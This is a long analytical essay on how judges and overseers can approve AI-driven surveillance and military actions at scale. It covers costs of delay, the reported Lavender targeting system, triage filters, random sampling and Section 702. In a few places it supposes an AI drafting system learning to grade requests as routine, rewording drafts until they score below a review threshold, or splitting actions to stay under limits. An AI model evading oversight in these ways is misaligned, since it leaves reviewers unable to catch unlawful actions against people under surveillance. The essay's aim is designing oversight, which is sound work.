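A judge who reviews an action late can still prevent some of the harm, and how much depends on what someone can reverse. Waiting for prior approval is worthwhile when

*p × H × (1 − r) > D*

Here *p* is the chance that the approver would rightly stop the action, *H* is the harm a wrongful action does, *r* is the share of that harm a later refusal could undo, and *D* is the expected loss from waiting.

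Suppose *p* is 1 in 100, a wrongful week of interception scores 10 for harm, and stopping and deleting would undo 80 percent of that harm. Prior approval is then worth 0.02. If a mistaken air strike scores 10,000, none of it reversible, prior approval is worth 100, or 5,000 times as much. These scores are invented, and people will disagree about them, but under almost any plausible scores prior approval would be worth far more for the strike.

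The inequality assumes that a judge is as likely to stop a bad action afterwards as beforehand. That is doubtful if the judge knows the interception turned up a bomb. There is some protection under the British code, because when an official has signed an urgent warrant, commissioners are to base their review on a written record of what the minister heard, including notes made at the time.

The harm from waiting also has to be real. A case can feel urgent merely because an AI system finished its part in seconds. But if the system searches five years of travel records and names a suspect, that person has probably been around for most of that time and will usually be just as easy to watch tomorrow.

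| AI-driven action | What someone can undo later | Real cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking hostile traffic on a government network | Nearly everything, within seconds | High, because the attack may spread |
| Naming a suspect from data already held | Most of it, if nobody has acted on the name | Usually low |
| Intercepting a phone | The recordings, but not what people learned from them | Low in a long investigation, high in a kidnapping |
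| Hacking a device | Access and copied data, but not always damage | Depends on whether the device will be reachable later |
| Disrupting another state's network | Sometimes the outage, but not its effects or any retaliation | High only while an attack is under way |
| Killing a person | Nothing | High if the person is about to attack, otherwise often low |

It is easy to justify letting a machine block network traffic on its own, since a mistake does little harm and a delay may do a lot, and making it wait before killing someone who poses no immediate threat. The difficult cases are irreversible actions for which waiting is also very harmful, such as disabling another state's servers during an attack. A judge or senior official could approve in advance what may trigger the system, which responses it may choose and how far they may go. That approver would need to know how the system behaves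 in situations nobody has seen yet, which is much harder than reading a warrant application. The two months or so that the FISC and the government spend on section 702 would be a more realistic model for this review than a week.

### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known accounts of very brief approval come from the war in Gaza, where military officers approved strikes without a judge. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Some said an officer spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. They said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

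The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its rules required analysts to verify independently that each target was lawful. The two accounts conflict over what the system did. They conflict less over the review than they seem to, because an officer under pressure can complete a required independent examination in 20 seconds.

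In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the day of the Hamas attack had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said it had continued to follow the law. The report is consistent with the claim that commanders wanted many more strikes, quickly, but it doesn't establish how long officers spent on each name. The evidence for that still comes mostly from anonymous interviews.

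If the 20-second figure is roughly right, a shortage of officers does not explain it well. At ten minutes a name, 20 officers working eight-hour days could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 39 days. The same investigation reported that the army often struck suspects at home at night, when a strike could usually have waited another ten minutes for checking. On this account, the officers hurried because their commanders wanted a high rate of strikes, and a faster approval procedure would not have improved the review.

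American policy does not require a person to approve every strike. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, so they approve the system instead of each attack. The directive exempts from this review some human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle one by one. The exemption is sensible because waiting is dangerous in these cases and the target is usually a missile or a drone.

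The policy is now under revision. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and accountable. It gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive so that AI respects the chain of command. This safeguard is different from independent approval, because a weapon could do exactly what its commander wants with nobody outside the chain of command in a position to object.

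### Whether delay is a cost or a purpose

Some defenders of prior approval would say that its slowness also has a benefit and is part of why it works, because an agency that can get only so many approvals has to decide which cases matter. A week's wait and a lawyer's questions discourage trivial requests, much as the effort of finding a judge once discouraged American police from making them. Rozenshtein makes a similar argument about the presidency, that governments restrain themselves partly because they can't do everything at once.

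Time also lets people find mistakes. The FISC's lawyers use the week before a ruling to question the government, and they sometimes call a meeting. Walton reported that 24.4 percent of the matters submitted between July and September 2013 changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions, though he warned that it takes judgement to decide which changes count as substantive. Much of this probably couldn't have happened in an hour.

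Opponents of delay can argue that a week's reflection is worthless to a kidnapping victim. They can also argue that if an adversary's system can take over a power grid in three minutes, a state that needs an hour to authorise each response will act too late to stop it. Delay holds up sound requests as long as unsound ones, and a well-staffed agency can tolerate it better than a small police force, regardless of which has the stronger case.

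I find the case for delay convincing only for time that somebody uses to think.

In the queue with 7.9 arrivals a day, a request takes ten days on average, and the judge spends about an hour of that time reading it. The rest of the wait adds nothing to the review and encourages agencies to use the urgent route or ask for broader warrants. A deliberate delay would need a fixed length and purpose, such as one day for a lawyer who had no part in the application to argue against it.

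The argument that faster adversaries leave no time for approval applies to stopping an attack under way, but much less to retaliation or choosing whom to watch. Acting quickly is also dangerous. Rozenshtein's hypothetical agent had 99.7 percent confidence that it had found reconnaissance for an attack. If such a system were right 99.7 percent of the time and counterattacked after each of 1,000 similar alarms a year, about three of those counterattacks would be mistaken, and any of them might start a war.

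The law can sometimes remove delay and still require approval. British agencies need the Prime Minister's approval, as well as the usual double lock, to intercept the communications of a member of Parliament. The *Interception of communications code of practice* lets one of up to five ministers chosen in advance decide instead if the request is urgent and the Prime Minister is incapacitated or has no secure connection. That minister cannot be the one issuing the warrant.

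Splitting an action into an immediate step and one that waits for approval can also help. A cyber agent could block an intrusion at once, because blocking is easy to reverse, and leave any counterattack to a person. In surveillance, a phone company could preserve a suspect's messages immediately and hand them over only once a judge had approved. The agency would lose little by waiting, and if the judge refused, its analysts would not have seen the messages. This would not help in a kidnapping, where investigators need to read the messages straight away.

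## Triage of the actions a judge must see

Preserving a suspect's messages gives a judge more time, but the judge still has to decide every case. Triage sorts requests by risk so that only some receive a judge's full examination.

Britain already has a rough form of this triage, since the law requires a Judicial Commissioner's approval for only about 2 percent of warrants and authorisations. Parliament chose which ones need approval mostly by the method an agency uses. An agency needs a commissioner's approval to read someone's messages, but usually not to get a list of the numbers they called.

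If AI systems multiplied the requests that a judge must see, somebody would have to sort them more finely. That would mean deciding what to rank, who ranks it, and what happens to requests that rank too low to reach a judge.

### What to rank

The obvious way to rank actions is by how intrusive they are, but the surveillance method is a poor guide to that. A month of location records can show where someone worships, which clinic they visit and where they spend the night, while an intercepted call may contain only small talk.

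Reversibility matters because a judge who refuses late can still stop a wiretap but not an air strike. The number of people affected matters too, since a request can cover one phone or a whole company's traffic.

The argument for ranking by novelty is that earlier requests provide some evidence about how similar ones turn out, and a new kind of request has no such record. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies, describes two requests involving something new that the FISC refused in 2025. In January the court turned down an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique, because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the facilities involved. In February it turned down a new programme for collecting intelligence on the drug trade. These refusals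 are weak evidence for ranking by novelty, because opinions that break new legal ground are more likely to become public than routine refusals. Novelty may also become harder to spot, since a language model can describe an untried technique in phrases borrowed from approved applications.

A good ranking accounts for both the chance that something is wrong with a request and the harm that would result. Suppose one request has a 50 percent chance of lacking a reference number, which would do 1 unit of harm. Another, to hack a newspaper's servers, has a 1 percent chance of being unlawful, which would do 1,000 units. The expected harm is 0.5 units for the first request and 10 for the second, but a filter that ranked requests only by the chance of error would put the first ahead of the second.

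### A filter for a million actions

Suppose AI systems propose a million actions in a year, and 1,000 of them are unlawful. A filter flags 95 percent of the unlawful actions and 2 percent of the lawful ones. Judges then receive 20,930 actions, of which 950 are unlawful and 19,980 are lawful. That is about three times what the UK commissioners now handle, and only one flagged action in 22 is unlawful. The other 50 unlawful actions go ahead without a judge seeing them.

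The filter correctly clears 98 percent of lawful actions, yet most of the actions it flags are lawful. For every unlawful action there are 999 lawful ones, and the filter wrongly flags about 20 of them.

Tightening the filter is the obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks, which the table shows. In the model behind it, the filter gives every action a risk score, and the scores of lawful and unlawful actions form two bell curves of the same width. The judges are assumed to have the 1,040 days a year that British commissioners provide and to spend all of them reviewing actions.

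| Filter setting | Actions sent to judges | Share that are unlawful | Time for each | Unlawful actions no judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 85,800 | 1 in 87 | 5 minutes | 10 |
| As in the example | 20,930 | 1 in 22 | 22 minutes | 50 |
| Tightened to today's UK volume | 7,210 | 1 in 8 | 65 minutes | 114 |
| Tighter still | 1,730 | 1 in 2.4 | 4.5 hours | 271 |

Tightening the filter until judges see only as many cases as they do today cuts their work by two-thirds, but it more than doubles the number of unlawful actions that escape them. Tightening it further lets even more unlawful actions through for each case removed from their workload.

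But judges also miss things, and they may miss fewer when they have more time and when bad requests are more common. If they overlooked 20 percent of the unlawful actions at the original setting, 190 would get past them, for a total of 240 with the 50 that the filter missed. Tightening the filter to today's volume would let through the same total if the judges' miss rate fell to about 14 percent. That seems possible, given that radiologists missed far fewer cancers when cancers were common, but nobody has measured the effect on judges.

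The example favors the filter in two ways. It treats the 95 percent figure as known, but nobody can work that figure out without examining some of the actions the filter let through. It also leaves out which 50 actions the filter misses. A filter that reads only the application will tend to pass an officer's false but plausible statement, and it will make the same mistake every time. The 50 could all come from one faulty method of identifying suspects, and they could all affect the same group of people.

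### Applicants who grade their own requests

Applicants usually know the most about their own requests, but letting them rank those requests can strain the approving office. British authorities already grade the urgency of their requests for communications data. Priority 2, the highest grade the approving office handles, is only for urgent operational needs. IPCO noted in its 2024 report that a growing number of applications carried this grade and were putting pressure on its resources. The share reportedly reached 25 percent in April 2024, delaying routine work, and fell to 18 percent by November after IPCO intervened. At that year's average of about 27,000 applications a month, a fall of that size would mean roughly 1,900 fewer Priority 2 requests each month.

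The applicants need not have been dishonest. An investigator with a live case will often think it urgent, and a busy office gives them a strong reason to say so. In the simplest model of a queue with two grades, where staff take urgent requests first,

*routine wait ÷ urgent wait = 1 / (1 − share of capacity in use)*

When the office is using half its capacity, a routine request waits twice as long as an urgent one. At 90 percent of capacity it waits ten times as long, and at 99 percent a hundred times. So requesters are more tempted to overstate urgency as the office gets busier, which is when accurate grades matter most. If they all do, urgent requests wait as long as they would with no grades.

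IPCO could at least see this problem, because it received every misgraded request. Triage by risk would reverse the incentive, so an agency that wanted a quick approval would grade its requests too low, and the people who might notice would never see them. If an agency set up its drafting system to minimise delays, the system might learn to describe requests as routine without being told to.

A legislature could rank the actions, and applicants would find it hard to manipulate, but it can only write broad rules. The approving body's own staff could sort requests one by one. At one minute each, a million requests would take 2,222 working days, or only about ten people working full-time for a year. But a person can read about 240 words in a minute, so staff would be sorting by the summary at the top of each request, which the applicant writes. An AI adviser could read more of the file, but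 staff would then depend on the adviser.

### Splitting a serious action into minor ones

People who know where a threshold is can stay just below it. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report.

An agency could do something similar with surveillance. Suppose a triage rule scores every action for intrusion and sends those above 10 to a judge. Hacking an activist's phone scores 24. The agency could instead take a dozen actions that score 2 each, such as buying some of her location data from a broker, requesting a week of call records and checking the number-plate cameras near her home. It would learn much of what it would have found on her phone, and no judge would see any of the actions.

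AI agents could produce this result without anyone trying to evade a judge, because they normally break a task into small steps and may hand some of them to other agents. In the companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that errors compound across such steps. They recommend that whoever runs the software coordinating the agents keep oversight coherent across the whole chain.

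The usual defence is to count cumulative effect, with the triage system keeping a running total of points for each person. In the activist's case, a limit of 10 points in any 90 days would send her whole file to a judge at the sixth action. The judge could then ask what all six were for, a question no single request would have prompted.

This defence needs a record of who each action affects, and agencies often don't know. ODNI counts each phone number or email address as a separate target until an agency has information linking it to others. A running total would have the same weakness, so an activist with four unlinked accounts would have four totals, each starting from zero. The total would also have to combine actions by the police, the intelligence agencies and the tax authority. That would require a central list of everyone the state has looked at, which would itself be a serious intrusion.

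A total for each person also misses an agency that takes one minor action against each of 500,000 people, so the system would need a second total for each operation or programme.

Counting cumulative effect also adds to the judges' load, and how much it adds depends heavily on how active the agencies are. Suppose agencies take an average of two minor actions against each of 100,000 people in a 90-day period, distributed at random (a Poisson distribution). About 1,700 people would reach six actions by chance. If AI raised the average to three, about 8,400 would, more cases in three months than the British commissioners considered in all of 2024. Raising the limit would reduce the number of cases but give agencies more room to split their actions.

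It might be simpler for a judge to approve whole operations rather than individual acts. Bengio and colleagues cite a Google Cloud proposal to bundle an agent's actions so that a person can reverse the whole bundle at once. A judge could approve similar bundles after reading the agency's plan, including what it wants to learn and which steps it expects to take. The judge would see the purpose of the operation but would have to trust the agency to follow the plan.

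### What happens to everything else

A government still needs a way to handle requests that never reach a judge. It could forbid the requested actions, let a less senior official decide, allow the actions and inspect some of them afterwards, or cover them with one broad approval.

Britain mostly uses officials and inspectors, rather than judges, to check state actions. Officials outside the police decide most requests for communications data, while public authorities authorise many other activities themselves. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) carried out 393 inspections in 2024, but it oversees about 600 authorities.

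The worst outcome of triage is that the actions not sent to a judge get no review at all. Britain's data protection regulator adopted a new approach to sorting complaints, and critics accused it of ignoring thousands of them. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics liken the approach to a "digital bin" and that the regulator faces a threat of legal action. Those complainants could object when nothing happened because they knew they had complained, but targets of covert surveillance could not object to a missing review of surveillance they didn't know about.

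General approval saves the judge a lot of work, but the judge knows less about whose communications will be intercepted. Suppose an AI system checks 100,000 people to find those covered by the thematic warrant for visitors to a terrorist website. If 1,000 of them visit the site and the system wrongly matches 2 percent of the others, the agency will intercept the communications of nearly 3,000 people, two-thirds of whom have never been there. The commissioner approved a description that fits 1,000 people and would learn about the others only from an error report or an inspection. To foresee the extent of the intrusion, the commissioner would have to ask for the system's error rate before approving the warrant.

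### The numbers behind Section 702

Section 702, the American programme for surveillance of foreigners abroad, relies on general approval more than any other programme discussed here. ODNI estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025. They fell under four certifications, for foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, from April, the drug trade. Each certification covered about 87,000 targets on average. For surveillance that requires an individual finding of probable cause, the court issued 278 orders covering 606 targets, or about two targets per order.

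The number of Section 702 targets rose by about 58,000 people, or 20 percent, in 2025. The court issued three Section 702 orders that year, up from two, but the increase came from the new drug certification, which it refused once before approving. The court rules on certifications rather than individual targets, so it would have ruled on the same ones if the number of targets had doubled. ODNI does not attribute the growth to AI, but targets selected by AI would affect the court's workload just as little.

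These numbers understate what the court knows about the programme. The National Security Agency (NSA) must record the facts that justify targeting each phone number or email address. The Justice Department later reviews every targeting decision, and the government must report each known violation to the court. The judges can therefore see patterns of error across the whole programme, which a judge reading one warrant cannot. Their rulings can also affect many cases at once. The court refused the drug certification in February 2025, objecting that the rules for handling Americans' information did not include a strict enough test of necessity. The government amended the rules, and the court approved them 48 days later for every future target.

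The court does not check in advance whether the facts justify targeting any particular person. It relies on the Justice Department's reviewers to do that, and they have a capacity problem too. If each target needed only one decision a year, they would have about 1,590 decisions to review every working day.

Under Section 702, a general approval can also outlast the law behind it. The section lapsed in June, but collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to a Brennan Center calculation cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. An ordinary order against an American would have expired within 90 days.

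Intelligence leaders asked Congress in November to restore the section. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, likely to want reforms, took over. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided.

Much of the dispute is about which actions need a judge's approval. Agencies search data they have already collected for Americans' communications, and they approve these searches internally. More than 25 civil society groups want Congress to require a court order first. The table gives a rough estimate of the extra workload, assuming one FISC judge is on duty at a time and each search term needs its own order.

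| What the judge would approve | Requests a year | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| The present applications | 260 | 7.5 hours |
| Those, plus every term the FBI used to search for an American | 7,673 | 15 minutes |
| Those, plus the terms of the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center | 15,397 | 8 minutes |
| The present applications, plus individual orders for all Section 702 targets, at about two targets each | 160,700 | 44 seconds |

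Exceptions for emergencies would reduce the number of searches a judge would have to review, but internal rules have already reduced it much more. The FBI used 7,413 search terms in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, a drop ODNI attributes to technical and policy controls and more careful staff. At the 2022 volume, a judge would have had about one minute for each search. Tighter internal rules can therefore make outside approval feasible, though they don't replace it.

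The last row is no longer entirely hypothetical. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual order for each target once the certification expires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). But abolishing a general approval doesn't guarantee that a judge will look at each case. The government would surely drop most of the targets instead of filing 160,000 applications, and many applications could not meet the probable-cause test anyway. Some surveillance might also move out of the court's reach. The chairs of two Senate committees have asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order.

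### Approving the AI system itself

A general approval could also cover an AI system. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress ban AI by default from certain sensitive government functions, which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and prosecutions. To use a system for one of these, the president would have to send Congress a proposal. It would describe the system, its safeguards and its test results, and state who could use it, for what, and which later changes would need no further approval. Congress could amend the proposal, and the agency could use the system only after Congress passed a law allowing it. Testing and some narrow kinds of AI would have permission in advance.

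O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate doesn't vet every government employee, because doing so would leave it little time for anything else. But he argues that if a few AI systems could do nearly all the work of whole departments, their design would matter at least as much as the choice of department head.

Under his plan, the number of approvals depends on how many systems the government uses, not on how many actions they take. A system that took a million actions a year would still need only one law, so Congress could in principle keep up.

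Congress could also look for abuses that a judge would miss. O'Keefe imagines a system that combines data from many agencies, identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. A malicious government could use it to scrutinise its opponents and ignore its allies. Each judge who receives a warrant request might find good evidence against the suspect and rightly approve it, but could not tell from the application that the system was ignoring the government's allies. Somebody reviewing the whole system could test whether it treats both groups alike.

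Congress could not learn from test results whether the evidence against a particular suspect is any good. Approving a system is therefore a poor replacement for warrants, and O'Keefe presents it as an addition to other oversight.

O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical expertise. He would give it a new office of AI experts, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. Recent history suggests that expertise won't be enough. EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), a briefing from an American privacy group, points out that Congress could not agree on renewing Section 702 before it lapsed. Members had argued about the programme for years and had plenty of expert advice. Deadlock would at least favour caution under O'Keefe's plan, because an AI system would stay banned unless Congress passed a law allowing it, whereas Section 702 collection continued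 for months after its law lapsed.

Updates are a harder problem. O'Keefe would let agencies improve security or the user interface without asking, but would forbid them to adapt a system for riskier uses. Replacing the underlying AI model falls in between. The system's purpose would stay the same, but the test results Congress had relied on would describe a model the agency no longer used. Agencies would be stuck with old models if every replacement needed a new law, but Congress would soon know very little about what it had approved if none did.

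### The case for graduated review

Bengio and colleagues favour human decisions at defined points, with the amount of review depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Their main argument is that as AI agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, people cannot approve each one, and those who try develop approval fatigue. A person who sees only the important decisions is more likely to think about them.

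Several companies already work this way. OpenAI's Operator agent asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Singapore's framework for AI agents suggests that organisations require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies. Those categories are close to the criteria a judge would want, but they omit the number of people affected.

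The companion report also supports earned autonomy, in which an agent that has proved reliable needs fewer approvals. Data from Anthropic are somewhat encouraging. Experienced users of its agents approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising.

A surveillance system would take longer to earn autonomy. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of its requests were unlawful, judges would have to examine about 3,000 in a row and find nothing wrong. At 65 minutes each, this would take 42 percent of the British commissioners' time for a year. They would have to start again after any major change to the system, and the result would mean little if they had overlooked unlawful requests.

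A company's customer who lets an AI agent act without approval suffers much of the harm if it deletes the wrong files, but when an intelligence agency lets its system act without a judge, the harm falls on the person under surveillance, who has no say in the decision. The experience of companies is good evidence that reviewing everything fails, but weaker evidence that those who want the actions to go ahead will choose a sensible threshold for review.

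### Who sets the threshold

A critic of triage could go further and say that whoever sets the threshold holds the real power. In the filter example, tightening the setting to today's volume lets another 64 unlawful actions through without a judge approving them or a minister signing anything. An engineer changes a number, perhaps because the judges have complained about their workload, and the effect is the same as if a judge had wrongly approved 64 requests.

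This objection is correct about who holds the power, but it applies to every system in which judges don't see everything, including the present one. Parliament exercised the same power when it decided that most requests for call records would not need a judge. But Parliament debated that decision in public and wrote it into an Act, whereas an agency could change a filter's setting in an afternoon without telling anyone.

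The remedy is probably to require approval for the threshold itself. Section 702 offers a partial model, since the Attorney General adopts the rules for choosing targets but the court must approve them and can demand changes. An approving body could review an agency's filter in the same way and require the agency to get approval again before changing it. It could also keep the right to review any action below the threshold, so that the agency could never be sure which ones a judge would read.

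Publishing the exact threshold would be more open, but it would help agencies stay under it. An AI system that could test its drafts against the filter might reword a request until it scored below the threshold, without changing what the agency planned to do. The government could publish the criteria, the approver and the number of actions above and below the threshold, but withhold the scoring formula from the officials and systems that write the requests.

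Even then, a judge who approves a threshold needs to know how many unlawful actions would pass at each setting. The agency that runs the filter can easily count the actions it flags, but neither the agency nor the judge can fill in the last column of the filter table without examining some of the unflagged actions.

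## Reviewing a random sample

When a judge checks the actions that a filter has let through, choosing them at random is safest, because an agency that chose them itself would tend to pick good ones.

Sampling could also replace full review for most actions. The remaining protection would depend partly on whether the judge reads the sample before or after the agency acts.

### Before the act or after it

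When actions are sampled before they happen, a computer randomly picks, say, one proposed action in a hundred and holds it until a judge rules. The other 99 go ahead at once. Every target has the same chance of being protected by prior approval, but only the target of the held action is, because the judge can refuse that action before it happens.

In a stricter version, nobody is targeted until a judge has ruled on the whole batch. The agency submits 1,000 proposed actions together, the judge reads 50 chosen at random, and a single unlawful one among the 50 stops the batch. Factories accept or reject shipments of parts in much the same way. A ruling that lets the batch proceed is still a general approval, because the judge has not read the other 950 files. If ten of the 1,000 actions were unlawful, the judge's 50 would include none of them about 60 percent of the time, and the batch would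 go ahead.

A body that samples actions after they happen approves none of them in advance. British police inspectors call this dip sampling. *Dip sampling*, an entry in the glossary of the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, describes it as a way to determine whether a force is following correct procedures. Britain supervised interception this way before the 2016 Act. The Interception of Communications Commissioner, whose office IPCO later replaced, described the method in his 2012 report. He picked warrants at random, so that each had an equal chance of review, and read them on an inspection day up to a month later, by which time the agency could have been listening for weeks.

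If the computer chooses at random which actions to hold, it will sometimes delay the response to an urgent case, such as a kidnapping. Exempting urgent cases would solve this, but it would give officials one more reason to call a case urgent. The judge would therefore need to check the exempted cases afterwards, and at a higher rate than the rest.

### The chance of catching anything

Let *f* be the share of actions that the judge examines and *k* the number of unlawful ones. The chance that the sample misses any particular unlawful action is 1 − *f*. If the computer draws each action independently, the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *k* times. So

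*chance of examining at least one unlawful action = 1 − (1 − f)^k*

British commissioners now review about 7,000 requests a year. If they examined that many out of a million AI-driven actions, *f* would be 0.7 percent. Reviewers also miss some of the unlawful actions they examine, and if they missed half, *f* would in effect be 0.35 percent.

| Unlawful actions in the million | Chance of catching at least one | Chance if reviewers recognise only half |
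|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 7% | 3% |
| 100 | 50% | 30% |
| 500 | 97% | 83% |

The first row shows why judges should not rely on sampling for grave acts. If an agency hacks an opposition leader's phone once, a judge who samples at this rate has a 99.3 percent chance of missing it. A judge has to see every grave act, especially if nobody can reverse it.

In the last row, with 500 unlawful actions, the sample will almost certainly include at least one, but on average it will include only three or four. The other 496 or so take effect without a judge reading them, and finding the first few helps the people affected by the rest only if somebody then looks for those actions too.

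Sampling does cope well with growth. The chance of catching an unlawful action depends almost entirely on *f* × *k*, the number of actions examined multiplied by the share that are unlawful. If AI increases a million actions to ten million and one in 10,000 is still unlawful, 7,000 reviews will cover only 0.07 percent of the actions. But there will be 1,000 unlawful actions to find instead of 100, so the chance of catching at least one will still be 50 percent. If a judge had to approve every action, each would get a tenth of the time. By sampling, the judge would learn as much as before about how often the system breaks the law, though ten times as many people would be wrongly targeted.

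### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a judge examines a random sample of 300 actions and finds none unlawful. If 1 percent of all the actions were unlawful, a sample that size would still contain none about one time in 20. By the usual 95 percent standard, the judge can therefore rule out a rate much above 1 percent, but not a lower one. Among a million actions, a 1 percent rate would mean 10,000 unlawful ones.

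If reviewers find no unlawful actions in a random sample, the highest plausible rate of unlawful actions is, as a rough rule, three divided by the number examined. For a sample of 7,000, that is about 0.04 percent, or 430 unlawful actions in a million. If reviewers recognise only half of the unlawful actions they examine, the limit doubles to about 860 in a million.

This makes it hard to measure a fairly good filter. The filter in the earlier example let through 50 unlawful actions among the roughly 979,000 it did not flag. If judges spent nearly all their time reading 7,000 of the unflagged actions, they would find none of the 50 about 70 percent of the time. When tightened to today's volume, the filter let through 114, and judges would still find none about 45 percent of the time. With one year's sample, they could not reliably tell the two settings apart, though they would detect a filter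 that was letting through several thousand. Judges could combine samples from several years, but only if nobody had changed the AI system or the filter during that time.

### Weighting the draw towards risk

Judges will find far more unlawful actions with the same number of reviews if they draw most of their sample from the riskiest actions. In the filter example, the filter flags 20,930 actions, which include 950 of the 1,000 unlawful ones.

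| How judges spend 7,000 reviews | Unlawful actions examined, on average |
|---|---|
| At random from the whole million | 7 |
| 6,000 from the flagged actions, 1,000 from the rest | 272 |
| All from the flagged actions | 318 |

An approving body would find the most unlawful actions by reviewing only flagged ones, and an overworked body would be tempted to do so. If it used 1,000 of its reviews on a random sample of unflagged actions, it would find about 45 fewer unlawful actions, and in a normal year the sample would probably turn up none. But the sample can reveal a new kind of error that the filter misses. If such an error made 1 percent of the unflagged actions unlawful, that would be nearly 10,000 actions, and the sample would include about ten of them. Judges who read only flagged actions would not notice the error, because the filter would keep sending them the same sort of case as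 before.

The random draws also let judges estimate the total number of unlawful actions. One found among the 6,000 flagged actions they read represents about 3.5, because they read more than a quarter of all flagged actions. One found among the 1,000 unflagged actions they read represents about 979. An estimate based on a single case is very rough, but a judge should worry much more about an unlawful action in the unflagged sample than about one in the flagged sample.

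The unit the computer samples also matters. If an agency takes a dozen minor steps against one activist, a 0.7 percent sample has an 8 percent chance of including at least one of them. But a judge who receives only that step might see a routine request for a week of call records. Each draw would reveal more if the computer picked a person or an operation and the judge read everything the agency did in that case.

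### How Britain chooses what to inspect

IPCO's inspections are the nearest thing Britain has to sampling after the act. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, of which 157 were at police and law enforcement agencies, 84 at local authorities, 53 at prisons, 36 at the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, and 63 at other public bodies. The quarterly figures in IPCO's *Inspection statistics* add up to 538 for 2025, 37 percent more than in 2024. But these figures count visits, and a visit can involve any number of records, so nobody can work out *f* from them.

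Inspectors choose the records themselves, according to IPCO's *Selecting material for inspection*. They take a random sample and add cases that meet "priority factors", such as a likelihood of obtaining sensitive material, an earlier problem at the authority, or a concern that a Judicial Commissioner has raised. For a few powers, they examine every case. In 2024, for example, police authorised four children as informants, and inspectors examined all four cases.

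IPCO does not try to make its samples statistically representative, because it wants each inspection to give insight into how the particular authority works. The Los Angeles Police Department's *Search Warrant Applications and Supporting Affidavits Audit* (2013), by contrast, used what its internal auditors called a statistically valid stratified random sample. They divided the search warrant packages from August 2012 into groups and drew from each, for a total of 48. Such a sample can support an estimate for the whole department, but this one was small. Even if all 48 files were clean, up to about 6 percent of a large set of warrants could still be defective.

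IPCO has good reason for its approach. In 2013 the Interception of Communications Commissioner estimated that his inspectors read about 10 percent of the communications data applications from the larger users. At that rate, they would have a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one of ten unlawful applications. He still thought it more important to inspect and understand an authority's systems than to read more applications. Later events support him. GCHQ's missing storage devices came to light after IPCO asked GCHQ and MI5 in 2023 to check how they kept track of such equipment. Even reading every warrant would not have revealed the losses.

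But IPCO doesn't have a representative sample, so although it can say that it generally finds good compliance, it can't say what share of authorisations are unlawful. An approving body that let most AI-driven actions through unread would need that number. The body could estimate it by drawing a modest representative sample across all authorities, and could still carry out inspections.

A sample of an agency's records also misses any actions the agency didn't record. IPCO checks for these with what it calls a reverse audit. Inspectors get a selection of data directly from a telecoms company and look for the matching applications at the authority. If the company has handed over call records that match no application, something has gone wrong that couldn't be found from the authority's records alone. An equivalent for AI agents would start from the logs of the networks and databases they accessed,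 rather than from the agents' own reports.

### A quality check that changed nothing

The best test of random review comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals from former soldiers, mostly over disability payments. Each of its roughly 90 judges had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and a typical case ran to thousands of pages. For nearly 15 years the board drew 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions at random and sent them to full-time staff lawyers. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the board issued it.

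Because the draw was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been otherwise alike. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared them using the board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases. The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the higher court reversed the board.

One reason is that the reviewers were lenient. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers for a Stanford policy institute, reports that the reviewers found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the higher court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions the reviewers had judged free of error, the court reversed them or sent them back three-quarters of the time. That rate cannot be applied to all the board's decisions, because veterans with strong cases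 are more likely to appeal, but it is hard to reconcile with the 91 to 95 percent accuracy rate the board reported.

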